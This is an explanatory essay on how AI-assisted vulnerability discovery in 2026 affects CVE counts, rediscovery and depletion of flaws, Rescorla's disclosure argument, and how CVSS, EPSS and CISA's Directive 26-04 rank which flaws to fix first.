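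Still, there is no single right count of the fixes in a Microsoft release. The count of 200 for June's record release excludes 360 browser flaws that Microsoft patched that month. Browser flaws had become so numerous that Microsoft stopped listing those in Chromium, the code its Edge browser shares with Google's Chrome, in its security guide (Krebs on Security's *A Record Breaking Patch Tuesday for June 2026* (2026)). For July, Krebs on Security (2026) counted at least 570 fixes. Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) gives 621, plus about 480 in Chromium and Edge, and its author writes that "how to count this mess is anyone’s guess". July's total was therefore between 570 and about 1,100, depending on what one includes.

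*Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (Epoch AI, 2026) tracked a fixed list of 21 major vendors and open-source projects to see whether AI auditing was behind the wider surge. In June they published around 1,500 CVEs of high or critical severity, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. VulnCheck is not on the list, and GitHub is included only for flaws in its own products, so their cataloguing can't explain the jump. The timing alone doesn't prove that Mythos caused it, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which also has advanced security skills, in the same month as the Mythos announcement and gave trusted partners a specialized version in May.

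Mosk comes closer to a causal estimate by comparing the large US firms that had early access to Mythos with Chinese and Russian technology firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. Firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the excluded firms, although the two groups work under different disclosure rules. The excluded firms also had their own AI tools, so the result measures the advantage of Mythos over weaker models and probably understates what AI as a whole added.

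Cornelißen reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching drives most of the 2026 surge. The evidence supports him for the months after April, but not for the first four months, when most of the net growth matched what two issuers had added. The 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic don't count against him, because when a company like Microsoft uses Claude to find a flaw in its own product, the CVE may not credit Anthropic.

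### Two browsers with the same flaws

Suppose two browsers each start the year with 1,000 undiscovered vulnerabilities, equally serious and equally hard to find. During the year, each browser's developers add 100 more. The maker of browser A uses an AI auditor, and the maker of browser B relies on outside researchers. Both makers publish every flaw found, give each its own CVE and fix it promptly.

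| | Browser A (AI audit) | Browser B (no AI audit) |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities on January 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Added during the year | 100 | 100 |
| Found, published and fixed | 400 | 50 |
| Vulnerabilities on December 31 | 700 | 1,050 |

Browser A ends the year with a third fewer vulnerabilities than browser B, but a buyer who compared their CVE counts would think A was eight times worse.

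If browser A's maker grouped its fixes so that the 400 flaws shared 20 identifiers, browser A would look safer than browser B. That ranking would be right only by accident, since it would be the same if the audit had found 20 flaws in total. Something similar has happened with Firefox. By Gamblin's figures, Mozilla published only 176 CVEs from January to April, the period in which it released the Firefox version with the 271 Glasswing fixes, so many of those fixes can't have had their own identifiers.

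Auditing browser A could even make browser B look worse. If the AI auditor has already found the flaws that outside researchers would have found in A, those researchers may turn to B and raise its count, although its code has not changed. Mosk found this pattern among people paid to report flaws. After Mythos arrived, researchers who had previously worked only on the code of firms with access to it reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities in that code and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. The model may therefore have caused part of the rise at companies without access to it.

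### When a count is informative

A change in the count is good evidence of a change in the number of flaws if everything else in the formula stays the same. Suppose a company runs the same AI auditor, with the same instructions and computing budget, on two successive versions of its browser. The same team judges both sets of results, merges duplicates by a fixed rule and counts only high-severity flaws. The auditor finds 40 in the older version and 20 in the newer one. The newer version very likely has fewer flaws of the kinds this auditor can find, because chance alone would rarely produce so large a drop, though it could easily produce a drop from 4 to 2.

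If the auditor had a larger budget for the second run, it would find more flaws in identical code, and a looser severity rule would add minor bugs to the count. Comparing two products is harder than comparing two versions of one, even with the same auditor, because the auditor may be better at one product's programming language or have more code to read in one of them. Even a careful comparison of versions can't reveal types of flaws that the auditor always misses.

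By the same logic, if a company's code and rules have barely changed, a sudden rise in its CVEs mostly reflects more searching or better tools. Microsoft's total is therefore good evidence that AI auditors find a lot of flaws, but it is little help in judging whether Windows was safer in November than in January.

Supporters of AI auditing can reasonably reply that a rising count is good news when defenders are searching hard. The flaws were there already, and a published CVE often means that a fix exists, as it almost always does for the Linux kernel. Browser A's 400 CVEs represent 400 repairs, and preferring browser B because it has only 50 rewards its maker for not looking for flaws.

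The reply is right about browser A, but only because its maker fixed the flaws and most of them were old. If the maker had published 400 flaws and fixed none, the count would be the same, but browser A would be more dangerous than before because attackers could read about its weaknesses. The count would also be 400 if careless developers had introduced 400 new flaws and the auditor had caught them all, but browser A would be no safer than before. Even real fixes may not leave attackers short of flaws to use, and attackers use only a small share of published flaws anyway.

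Companies could help explain the rise in published vulnerabilities by including each flaw's age with its CVE, since a project's version history usually shows when the faulty code was added. If most of the flaws are years old, searching explains the rise, but if most are a few months old, developers are probably writing worse code or a lot more of it. Gamblin describes the 271 flaws in Firefox as legacy bugs, which suggests that Mozilla, at least, was fixing old mistakes.

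## Whether fixing found flaws leaves attackers fewer to use

Browser A's maker fixed 400 vulnerabilities, but fixing any one of them prevents attacks only if attackers would otherwise have rediscovered it. Fixing many flaws can also leave so few that attackers struggle to find any, but only if developers fix known flaws faster than they write new ones. The stock of undiscovered flaws then shrinks, which is called depletion. Long before AI auditors existed, researchers were debating how common rediscovery and depletion are.

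### Rescorla's argument

In 2004 the security engineer Eric Rescorla asked, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, whether the effort spent finding and publishing flaws made anyone safer. Publishing a flaw reveals it to every attacker, and many users take months to install the fix. Rescorla uses *C_pub* for the damage these users suffer from intrusions in the meantime.

Rescorla next assumes that an unknown flaw does no harm. If the finder keeps quiet, attacks can start only when somebody else finds the flaw. He assumes the worst case, that this person is always an attacker. The attacker uses the flaw in secret for a while, causing users harm *C_priv*. Then a victim notices, the vendor publishes a fix, and users suffer further harm *C_pub*.

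| | Nobody else finds the flaw | An attacker finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Finder reports it | *C_pub* | *C_pub* |
| Finder keeps quiet | 0 | *C_priv* + *C_pub* |

Let *p_r* be the chance of rediscovery. Reporting lowers the expected cost only if

*p_r* × (*C_priv* + *C_pub*) > *C_pub*.

If secret attacks would do as much harm as public ones, reporting a flaw is worthwhile when the chance that someone else will rediscover it is above 50%. If they would do a quarter as much, the chance must be above 80%. Rescorla expected secret attacks to do less harm, because fewer attackers know of the flaw and because it soon becomes public, by one estimate within about a month. So by his account, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only if someone else is very likely to find it.

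To estimate that chance, he assumed that people find flaws in random order, like drawing balls from a bag. If they are emptying the bag, they should draw fewer new flaws each month. If the rate stays level, the bag must be very large, and two people will rarely draw the same ball. On this assumption, a lack of depletion also means a lack of rediscovery. Where the rate does fall, he modeled the fall as exponential, so that the chance that someone finds a given flaw within *t* months is

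*p_r* = 1 − e^(−*t*/θ),

where θ is the average number of months before someone finds a flaw.

He tested this on ICAT, the US government database that later became the National Vulnerability Database. He took one version each of Windows, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux, each with 39 to 111 known flaws, and found no statistically significant fall in the rate of discovery for any of them. He then grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. He also pooled 1,391 flaws of all ages, although this exaggerates depletion because new programs can't yet have old flaws. The pooled data gave a θ of 48.6 months, or about a 22% chance of discovery in any one year. He estimated that, at best, half of all flaws are found in about two and a half years.

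Neither reading of the data favored reporting. If there is no depletion, *p_r* is close to zero and a report only adds *C_pub*. If there is slow depletion, somebody eventually finds every flaw, so keeping quiet only postpones the harm. But most people would rather suffer a loss later than now, so Rescorla discounted future harm at rates of 3% and 12% a year. At 3%, reporting is worthwhile only if the secret phase makes an attacker's discovery at least 12% more harmful than a defender's. At 12%, it must be at least 52% more harmful. He thought neither was likely.

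Rescorla argued that the evidence for a benefit from finding flaws was weak, but he didn't claim to have shown that finding them was useless. He also limited the argument to the routine publication of new flaws of familiar types. He wrote that automatic discovery might well be worthwhile, and that quicker patching would make disclosure look better by reducing *C_pub*.

### Do searchers look in the same places?

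The assumption that flaws are found in random order is the weakest part of the argument, and critics challenged it immediately. On a cryptography mailing list, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that the bugs he found were often ones others were likely to find, because experienced people tend to think alike. Rescorla replied that obvious flaws often survive for years in popular programs, even in obvious places such as the code that reads incoming network messages, which wouldn't happen if everyone were checking those places carefully. He concluded that searchers leave most code unexamined, so two of them could think alike and still rarely find the same flaw. He thought the order of discovery was "mostly random", but called this an empirical question.

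Christopher Cramer (2004), a security officer at Duke University, pointed out that discoveries come in clusters. When researchers recognize a new type of flaw, they search older programs for it. This had just happened with cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in other visitors' browsers. During such a rush, two people are much more likely to find the same flaw than the average over a program's lifetime suggests. Rescorla allows for this possibility but had too few flaws to test each type separately.

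Rescorla also conceded that some flaws might be obvious enough for several people to find while many others go unfound. This matters more than he suggested, because the flaws a finder reports would then be mostly the obvious ones. Their chance of rediscovery could be high even if the average flaw's chance is close to zero.

### How often two parties find the same flaw

The first good evidence came a year later, in Andy Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005). Ozment went through Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which credited outside reporters with finding 182 flaws. He read the reporters' public accounts or wrote to them, and confirmed that two or three reporters had independently found the same flaw in 14 cases, or 7.7%. This is probably an undercount, because Microsoft may not have credited everyone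 and a second finder had little reason to come forward once the patch was out. Ozment suggested several causes of rediscovery, including searchers using similar tools.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, did the same on a larger scale, with 2,679 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, nearly all of high or critical severity. More than one party had reported 340 of them (12.7%). The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, but OpenSSL's records are poor. For example, two teams found Heartbleed, its most famous flaw, within days of each other in 2014, and OpenSSL credited only one.

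These rates are from the October revision of the study. The July version used the Chrome database's "duplicate" labels, many of which marked flaws that Google's automatic testing system or a single person had reported twice. The revision counts a duplicate only if two different parties found the flaw, which lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. It still counts a duplicate when both parties used the same tool. Herr and colleagues argue that if a tool is widely available, attackers probably have it too.

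RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) approached the question from the attackers' side, using the records of a private group that had collected more than 200 exploits for unpublished flaws between 2002 and 2016. Exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, although a quarter lasted less than 18 months. Outsiders found and published about 5.7% of the flaws in the group's stock in a typical year, less than 1% over 90 days, and 40% over the whole 14 years.

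| Study | Flaws examined | What counted as rediscovery | Share rediscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 in Microsoft products | A second report, usually before the patch | 7.7% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Over 200 in a private stock | The public learning of the flaw within a year | 5.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | 2,679 in four open-source projects | A second report, usually before the patch | 12.7% |

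The rates differ partly because the studies compare different people. People who report Chrome flaws all study one product, often for the same rewards. The private group was probably looking for other kinds of flaws with other methods, as Ablon and Bogart suggest, so it had less in common with public researchers. The RAND estimates are also uncertain because the numbers are small, and nobody else can check them because the data are secret.

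None of the three studies measured *p_r*, the chance that an attacker finds a flaw that a defender already knows. Public duplicates may overstate it if attackers look elsewhere. They may also understate it, because attackers don't file reports and the counting largely stops when the patch comes out. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the duplicates arrived within a month of the original report. Still, all three studies found much more rediscovery than a nearly unlimited supply of flaws would produce.

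The person who rediscovers a flaw may also be another defender, who would report it. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) uses game theory to model who finds a flaw first. Malicious hackers tend to earn more from a flaw, so they are more willing to do the extra work of examining a closed system. In the model, open systems are therefore more likely to have their flaws found first by someone who will report them. This result is only theoretical, but it suggests that Rescorla's assumption that the rediscoverer is always an attacker is less realistic for open systems than for closed ones.

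### Whether the stock of flaws shrinks

Ozment also looked for depletion in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers advertised its security. He found two statistical models that fitted the 39 flaws reported in version 2.2 over 30 months. One gave an estimate of 4 remaining flaws and the other gave 11, but both estimates were far too low. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter followed version 2.3, released less than six months after 2.2, for seven and a half years. They counted 60 more flaws reported in code at least as old as version 2.3 after the first study's data ended.

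The longer study still found depletion, but at a slower rate. Ozment and Schechter traced each of 140 flaws to the release that introduced it and found that 87 were already in version 2.3. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant fall. In the best-fitting model, reports of old flaws slowed from about one every 20 days to one every 42 days. The model estimated that 68% of the old flaws had been found, which would leave about 42 undiscovered, though after the earlier failure there is little reason to trust that number. Half of the reported old flaws took at least 2.6 years to surface.

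Reports can also fall because people have stopped looking for flaws, and neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter had a measure of effort. This is a concern because Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people making security fixes to Mozilla and the web server Tomcat rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. OpenBSD was also a favorable case, because its developers worked unusually hard at removing flaws. Ozment and Schechter chose it on the reasoning that if even OpenBSD showed no improvement, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. They did find an improvement, but that result is harder to generalize to those projects.

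Later work found a similar pattern. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox. Both became less vulnerable with age, but developers today do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated that flaws in large open-source projects last about four years on average, from roughly two in Chromium to seven in OpenSSL.

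### How fast developers write new flaws

While OpenBSD's developers were fixing 87 old flaws, they were also adding new ones. The other 53 flaws found by the end of the study came in with the 14 later releases, which is about three new flaws for every five old ones. The true ratio was probably higher, because some of the newest flaws had hardly had time to surface. The amount of new code was a poor guide to the number of new flaws. Version 2.4 had 33 known flaws per million lines of new or changed code, and version 2.8 had none.

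Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities declined because people kept finding and fixing old flaws while developers added few new ones. These flaws are mistakes in handling a computer's memory, like the missing length check in the picture program. Around 2019, Google began writing more of Android's new code in languages that prevent most such mistakes, and it left most of the old code alone. *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (Vander Stoep, 2022) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, and from 76% to 35% of all Android vulnerabilities. Google put their share at 24% in 2024.

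The total fell much less, from about 290 vulnerabilities in 2019 to about 240 in 2022, based on the shares. Flaws of other kinds therefore more than doubled, from about 70 to nearly 160. Developers may have written more of them, or searchers may have turned to them as memory-safety flaws became scarcer. The Android figures are good evidence that one type of flaw was being depleted, but weaker evidence that attackers were short of flaws in general.

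### A stock of 1,000 flaws

Suppose a program has 1,000 undiscovered flaws, and attackers have a 5% chance of finding and using each one in the coming year. We should expect them to use 50. If an audit finds and fixes 200 of the flaws before the year begins, and everyone installs the fixes, 800 remain and we should expect attackers to use 40. The audit has cut both the number of flaws and the number we expect attackers to use by a fifth.

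But attackers rarely choose flaws at random. Suppose instead that 100 of the flaws are easy to find and useful once found, and that attackers use 40 of those in a year and only 10 of the other 900. How much the audit reduces risk then depends on which 200 flaws it fixes.

| Situation | Flaws attackers use, without the audit | With 200 fixed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers choose at random | 50 | 40 | 20% |
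| Attackers favor 100 flaws, and the audit fixes none of those | 50 | 47.8 | 4% |
| Attackers favor 100 flaws, and the audit fixes all of those and 100 others | 50 | 8.9 | 82% |
| Attackers choose at random, and developers add 250 flaws | 62.5 | 52.5 | 16% |

In the last row, developers write 250 new flaws at the start of the year. Attackers use 52.5 flaws, but would have used 62.5 without the audit, so the audit prevents as many attacks as in the first row. Someone who compared one year with the next would wrongly conclude that the audit had failed, because attackers use more flaws than they would have used in the original program.

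In the table, attackers make a fixed effort and take whatever they find. Some attackers instead need a certain number of working flaws and will search until they have them. If they need 50, fixing 200 at random won't stop them, but they will have to search about 25% more. This may still be useful, since it deters attackers with small budgets.

These results also depend on how many flaws the program originally had. If it had 10,000, the same 200 fixes would remove only 2% of the expected attacks.

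### Estimating the number left

Two auditors can estimate the total number of flaws by comparing their lists. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one auditor finds 60 flaws and another finds 50, and 10 flaws are on both lists. The second auditor found 10 of the first auditor's 60, or one in six. If she finds one in six of all flaws, her 50 are a sixth of the total, so there are about 300:

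60 × 50 ÷ 10 = 300.

The two lists together contain 100 different flaws, so about 200 of the estimated 300 remain to be found. The estimate is rough even when the method works, because it depends on the small number of flaws that appear on both lists. If chance had put 6 flaws on both lists instead of 10, the estimated total would be 500, and with 15 it would be 200.

The method assumes that a flaw on the first auditor's list is as likely as any other flaw to be on the second's. If the auditors divide the program between them, their lists will barely overlap and the estimate will be far too high. The estimate will be too low if they look in the same places, which is the dangerous error because it makes the program look nearly clean.

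AI auditors are likely to make this error. Two companies may use the same model, or models trained on much the same code and public write-ups of past flaws. Such models probably recognize the same patterns and miss the same unfamiliar ones. Two runs of one model are not independent searches either, and duplicates make up 22% of the entries in Glasswing's ledger.

For example, suppose that 100 of a program's 1,000 flaws are easy for a particular model to find and 900 are hard. Each search with the model has a 50% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 1% chance of finding each hard one. Two companies each run one search. Each finds about 59 flaws, 50 easy and 9 hard, and about 25 are on both lists. The overlap method then estimates the total as 59 × 59 ÷ 25, or about 139. The companies have found 93 different flaws between them, so they would conclude that about 46 remain, when 907 do.

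Auditors that work very differently, such as a model, a fuzzer (a program that feeds software random input) and a human specialist, would give a better estimate, though they would still miss some of the same flaws. Another check is to plant flaws in a copy of the program and see what share the model finds. This works only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones. Published flaws are a poor substitute, because the model's training data may describe them.

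### Many searchers with similar models

The same example shows how shared models affect Rescorla's argument. On average, a search finds 5.9% of the program's flaws. If other parties found flaws at that rate and at random, a flaw that one company had just found would have a 5.9% chance of being found by another party's search. But 50 of the company's 59 finds are plain flaws, and another search with the same model has a 50% chance of finding each of those. This raises the average chance of rediscovery to about 43%, seven times as high, even though each search still finds only 5.9% of the flaws on average.

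The table below extends this calculation to more parties and shows how much harm the secret phase would have to do, compared with the public phase, for reporting to be worthwhile under Rescorla's inequality.

| Other parties searching | Chance of rediscovery, random searches | Secret harm needed | Chance of rediscovery, same model | Secret harm needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 16 × *C_pub* | 43% | 1.4 × *C_pub* |
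| 5 | 26% | 2.8 × *C_pub* | 83% | 0.2 × *C_pub* |
| 20 | 70% | 0.4 × *C_pub* | 88% | 0.1 × *C_pub* |

If there is only one other searcher, who chooses at random, Rescorla is right, and the finder should keep quiet unless secret attacks would be extraordinarily harmful. If five others are using the same model as the finder, a fairly small amount of harm from secret attacks is enough to justify a report. The companies that make the models could measure how closely they agree by running rival models on the same code and comparing the flaws each one finds.

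AI auditing also shortens the delay that Rescorla counted in favor of silence. In his model, a flaw that its finder kept quiet about stayed hidden for four years on average, and at a discount rate of 12%, putting off the harm for that long was worth a lot. If other people's AI models find the flaw within three months, the delay is worth only about 3% of the harm. Rescorla's case for silence therefore looks much weaker for flaws that current AI models find easily.

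Two things limit this conclusion. The table treats every other searcher as an attacker, as in Rescorla's worst case. If most are defenders, one of them will soon report the flaw anyway, and the first finder's report brings the fix forward by only a few weeks. AI may also raise *C_pub* by shortening the time from patch to exploit. Reporting then does more harm unless users also install fixes faster.

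Shared models could also deplete the plain flaws quickly. If developers fix everything that each search finds, five searches leave about 3 of the 100. An attacker with the same model would find very little in the old code and would do better to search code written since. Nearly all of the 900 obscure flaws would remain, and Rescorla's reasoning would still apply to most of them. But a stronger model would make some of them plain, at about the same time, to everyone who had it. Defenders would then need to search with it and install the fixes before attackers got a model as good. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first in an attempt to give them that time.

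## Severity scores and the chance of attack

Defenders who get a strong model before attackers do still have to fix what it finds, and they can't fix everything at once. The order matters a great deal because attackers use only a small share of published flaws. Under the formula for risk reduced, defenders should start where *p* × *H*, the chance of attack times the harm, is largest. *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* (Carpenter, 2026) reports that security teams usually start from a severity score. That score gives a rough idea of *H* but is a poor predictor of *p*.

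### Scoring one flaw with CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) grades the severity of flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, the association of security response teams, maintains it, and *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) calls it the industry standard. This section uses version 3.1 rather than 4.0 because it is still in wide use and its arithmetic is easier to follow. An assessor answers eight questions, and each answer has a fixed value. The table shows how the caption flaw on the clinic's website scores, assuming an attacker can use it to take over the server.

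| Question | Answer for the caption flaw | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Where must the attacker be? | Anywhere on the internet | 0.85 |
| Does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control? | No | 0.77 |
| Does the attacker need an account? | No | 0.85 |
| Must another person do something first? | No | 0.85 |
| Does the damage reach beyond the flawed component's own domain? | No | Selects the formula |
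| How much private data can the attacker read? | All of it | 0.56 |
| How much data can the attacker change? | All of it | 0.56 |
| Can the attacker shut the system down? | Completely | 0.56 |

The values from the first four questions give a number for how easy the attack is:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89.

The values from the last three give a number for the damage. Each 0.56 leaves 0.44 of that kind of protection intact, so

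6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) = 5.87.

The sum is 9.76, which the rules round up to 9.8. Tripwire's *Understanding Microsoft's CVSS v3.1 Ratings and Severity Scores* lists the severity bands: low up to 3.9, medium up to 6.9, high up to 8.9, and critical from 9.0.

None of the eight questions covers whether anyone wants to attack the program, how many people run it, or whether an exploit exists. The stamp-cataloguing program would also score 9.8 if it had the same mistake in a page open to the internet. CVSS has optional adjustments for these factors, but people usually see the unadjusted base score. According to its documentation, CVSS measures technical severity and not risk, as Empirical Security's *EPSS* points out, but many practitioners expect it to track attacks.

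Assessors also answer the questions differently. For one flaw from 2019, VulnCheck answered that the attacker needed no account, while NIST's analysts answered that someone attacking from the same machine would normally have one. If the flaw gives full control, that difference lowers the score from 8.4 to 7.8. According to NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 06/13/2026* (2026), the two agreed on 84.4% of individual answers. Each flaw has eight answers, so they disagreed on more than one per flaw on average.

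### How few published flaws attackers use

*VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck found first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in those months. This percentage peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck still put it at about 1.4% in November.

The number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% compared with the previous six months. The fall occurred because the number of CVEs rose faster, by 45%.

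The 1.4% only approximates the share of 2026's flaws that attackers have used, because the 495 include flaws published in earlier years and attackers will start using some of 2026's flaws later. The median gap between a flaw's publication and its listing as exploited was 80 days. The number of CVEs also grows whenever more organizations begin issuing identifiers. For that reason, Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, shows the two counts side by side and never divides one by the other. The ratio is still good enough to show that attackers use one or two flaws in every hundred.

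Flaws found with AI look much the same so far. Garrity matched 1,061 of them against VulnCheck's catalogue and found that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%.

### Coverage and efficiency

Because attackers exploit so few flaws, any rule for choosing what to fix first needs to be judged by two measures. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the rule selects. Efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit.

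Suppose an organization's software has 10,000 known flaws, and attackers will exploit 140 of them. A severity rule selects 4,000 flaws, including 110 of the 140. Its coverage is 110 ÷ 140, or 79%, and its efficiency is 110 ÷ 4,000, or under 3%.

| Rule | Flaws selected | Exploited flaws caught | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything | 10,000 | 140 | 100% | 1.4% |
| Pick 4,000 at random | 4,000 | 56 | 40% | 1.4% |
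| Severity rule | 4,000 | 110 | 79% | 2.8% |
| Better rule, one-sixth of the work | 667 | 110 | 79% | 16% |

Choosing at random would have reached 40% coverage, so coverage alone makes the severity rule look better than it is. The rule is only twice as efficient as random choice, and staff make about 35 fixes that prevent no attack for every useful one.

AI auditing could make the severity rule less efficient without changing the risk of attack. If auditors publish another 10,000 flaws with the same mix of scores and attackers use none of them, the rule selects 8,000 flaws in total, and attackers still use only 110 of those. Coverage stays at 79%, but efficiency drops to 1.4%.

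Real severity rules have done about as badly as the invented one. *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System* (Roytman and Jacobs, 2019) estimated that fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more gave coverage of 45–65% and efficiency of 5–7%. That rule now selects more than half of all published CVEs, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. Severity still carries some information. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, Microsoft, 2026) found that attacks concentrate in a small subset of CVEs with high impact.

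Neither measure accounts for harm. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of all exploited CVEs appear in no more than 0.02% of organizations, and fewer than 5% appear in more than 10%. Coverage of 79% would be a poor result if the 30 flaws that the severity rule missed included a widespread one.

### Predicting attacks with EPSS

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates *p* directly by giving each published CVE a probability that someone will exploit it within the next 30 days. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes it as a machine-learning model that is updated daily and draws on about 1,400 signals, including published exploit code and threat reports. If the estimates are accurate, attackers will exploit about two of every hundred flaws scored at 0.02 within 30 days.

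Empirical Security, which builds EPSS, released version 5 on June 15, 2026. The company tests each version on how well it ranks flaws that attackers later exploited above those they didn't. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.025. On the same data from May, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633. Cyentia found that version 3, now two versions old, could match the coverage of the CVSS "7 or more" rule with one-sixth of the effort. The last row of the table comes from that finding.

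Empirical Security also sells a stronger model. It reports that from January to May 2026, the 2% of flaws the model ranked highest covered 75% of those exploited, with an efficiency of 90%. Raising coverage to 90% meant selecting the top 7%, which by my arithmetic lowers efficiency to about 30%.

These results look far better than one would expect from a base rate of 1.4%, partly because Empirical Security counts exploitation more broadly. It has evidence of attacks on about 12,000 flaws every month (Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*), while VulnCheck added 495 in half a year. The 12,000 include old flaws that attackers try repeatedly, and these repeat attacks are fairly easy to predict. Forecasting the first attack on a new flaw is harder, and the published scores don't separate the two tasks.

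A member of the EPSS working group, writing for CERT/CC, objected that important details of the model were closed even to the group, and that nobody guaranteed the donated data would keep coming. EPSS also estimates the probability of an attack somewhere in the world, so an organization still has to work out whether its own systems are exposed.

### Lists of exploited flaws

Many organizations simply fix whatever is on CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list. This is efficient because every flaw on the list has already been used in an attack, but the list leaves out flaws that attackers haven't yet exploited. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list at CISA, complains in *KEVology* that people treat it as a compliance checklist, which was never its purpose.

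CISA's list is also incomplete. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against vulnerable machines it had put online as decoys, and only 12 of them (20%) were on the list. In November, attackers went after eight flaws in OpenEMR, a health-records program, and began on five of them within a day of VulnCheck giving them identifiers. None of the eight was on CISA's list on December 4, when *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) described the attacks. VulnCheck sells a rival source of data and chooses which decoys to run, so 20% is a rough figure, but it is low enough to show that a flaw's absence from CISA's list is weak evidence of safety.

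### Decision trees and Directive 26-04

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with questions that lead to a recommended action. CISA developed it with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. In CISA's version, described by NetSec.News, the questions cover whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control it gives them, how much the organization's work depends on the system, and how an attack would affect the public. The answers lead to one of four outcomes, from "Track" (no immediate action) to "Act". SSVC does not produce a probability, so nobody can test it the way Empirical Security tests EPSS, but one could measure the coverage and efficiency of its "Act" label.

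CISA included a simpler decision tree in Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which it issued to US federal civilian agencies on June 10, 2026. The earlier directive gave agencies 14 days to fix most flaws on CISA's list, and six months for those with identifiers from before 2021. The new one asks four yes-or-no questions, with 16 possible combinations of answers. These details come from Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026).

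| On CISA's list? | System exposed to the internet? | Attack automatable? | Attacker's control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Either | Total | 3 days, plus a check for break-ins |
| No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| Yes | No | No | Partial | 14 days |
| No | No | Yes | Partial | 60 days |
| No | No | No | Partial | Next scheduled major upgrade |

Carpenter notes that CVSS plays no part in the deadlines. The caption flaw on a public website would get a three-day deadline even before any known attack, because an attacker could automate the attack and gain full control. The deadline can lengthen if an agency takes an exposed system off the internet, and it can shorten if CISA adds the flaw to its list.

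When CISA tried the rules on one large agency's records, only 1% of the vulnerability instances fell into the three-day class, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). Those figures measure the work saved, but the directive's coverage, meaning the share of attacks that would have hit the three-day class, is still unknown. Agencies have until December 7, 2026, to meet the deadlines. As of June, CISA had published SSVC answers for only 45.8% of CVEs, according to Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, so agencies had to judge the rest themselves.

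Sistany (2026) objects in *After Cheap Discovery* that three of the four questions are stand-ins for how likely someone else is to find the flaw. He argues that CISA chose them when outside discovery was rare, so a deep design flaw in an internal system now gets the lowest priority. The objection is weaker for published CVEs, because attackers can read about those without finding them. It does apply to intruders who are already inside a network and can reach systems that aren't exposed to the internet. Carpenter thinks such attacks are far less common than attacks on public-facing systems.

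### When the model, the firm and the maintainer disagree

A new finding by an AI auditor has no CVE, so it has no EPSS score and appears in no catalogue. Until someone publishes it, the only guide to its importance is someone's judgment of its severity. Anthropic's dashboard separately shows the severity judgments of Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer.

The three can differ widely without anyone making a mistake in the arithmetic. Suppose they all score the caption flaw.

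| Assessor | Assumptions | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Strangers can upload pictures, and the flaw gives full control | 9.8 (critical) |
| Outside firm | Strangers can upload pictures, but the flaw only crashes the program | 7.5 (high) |
| Maintainer | A user must open the picture on her own computer, and the flaw only crashes the program | 5.5 (medium) |

The model rated the worst case it could identify, the firm rated what it could reproduce, and the maintainer rated the program as she expects people to use it. If the clinic has put the program on its website, contrary to her expectation, her score is too low for the clinic.

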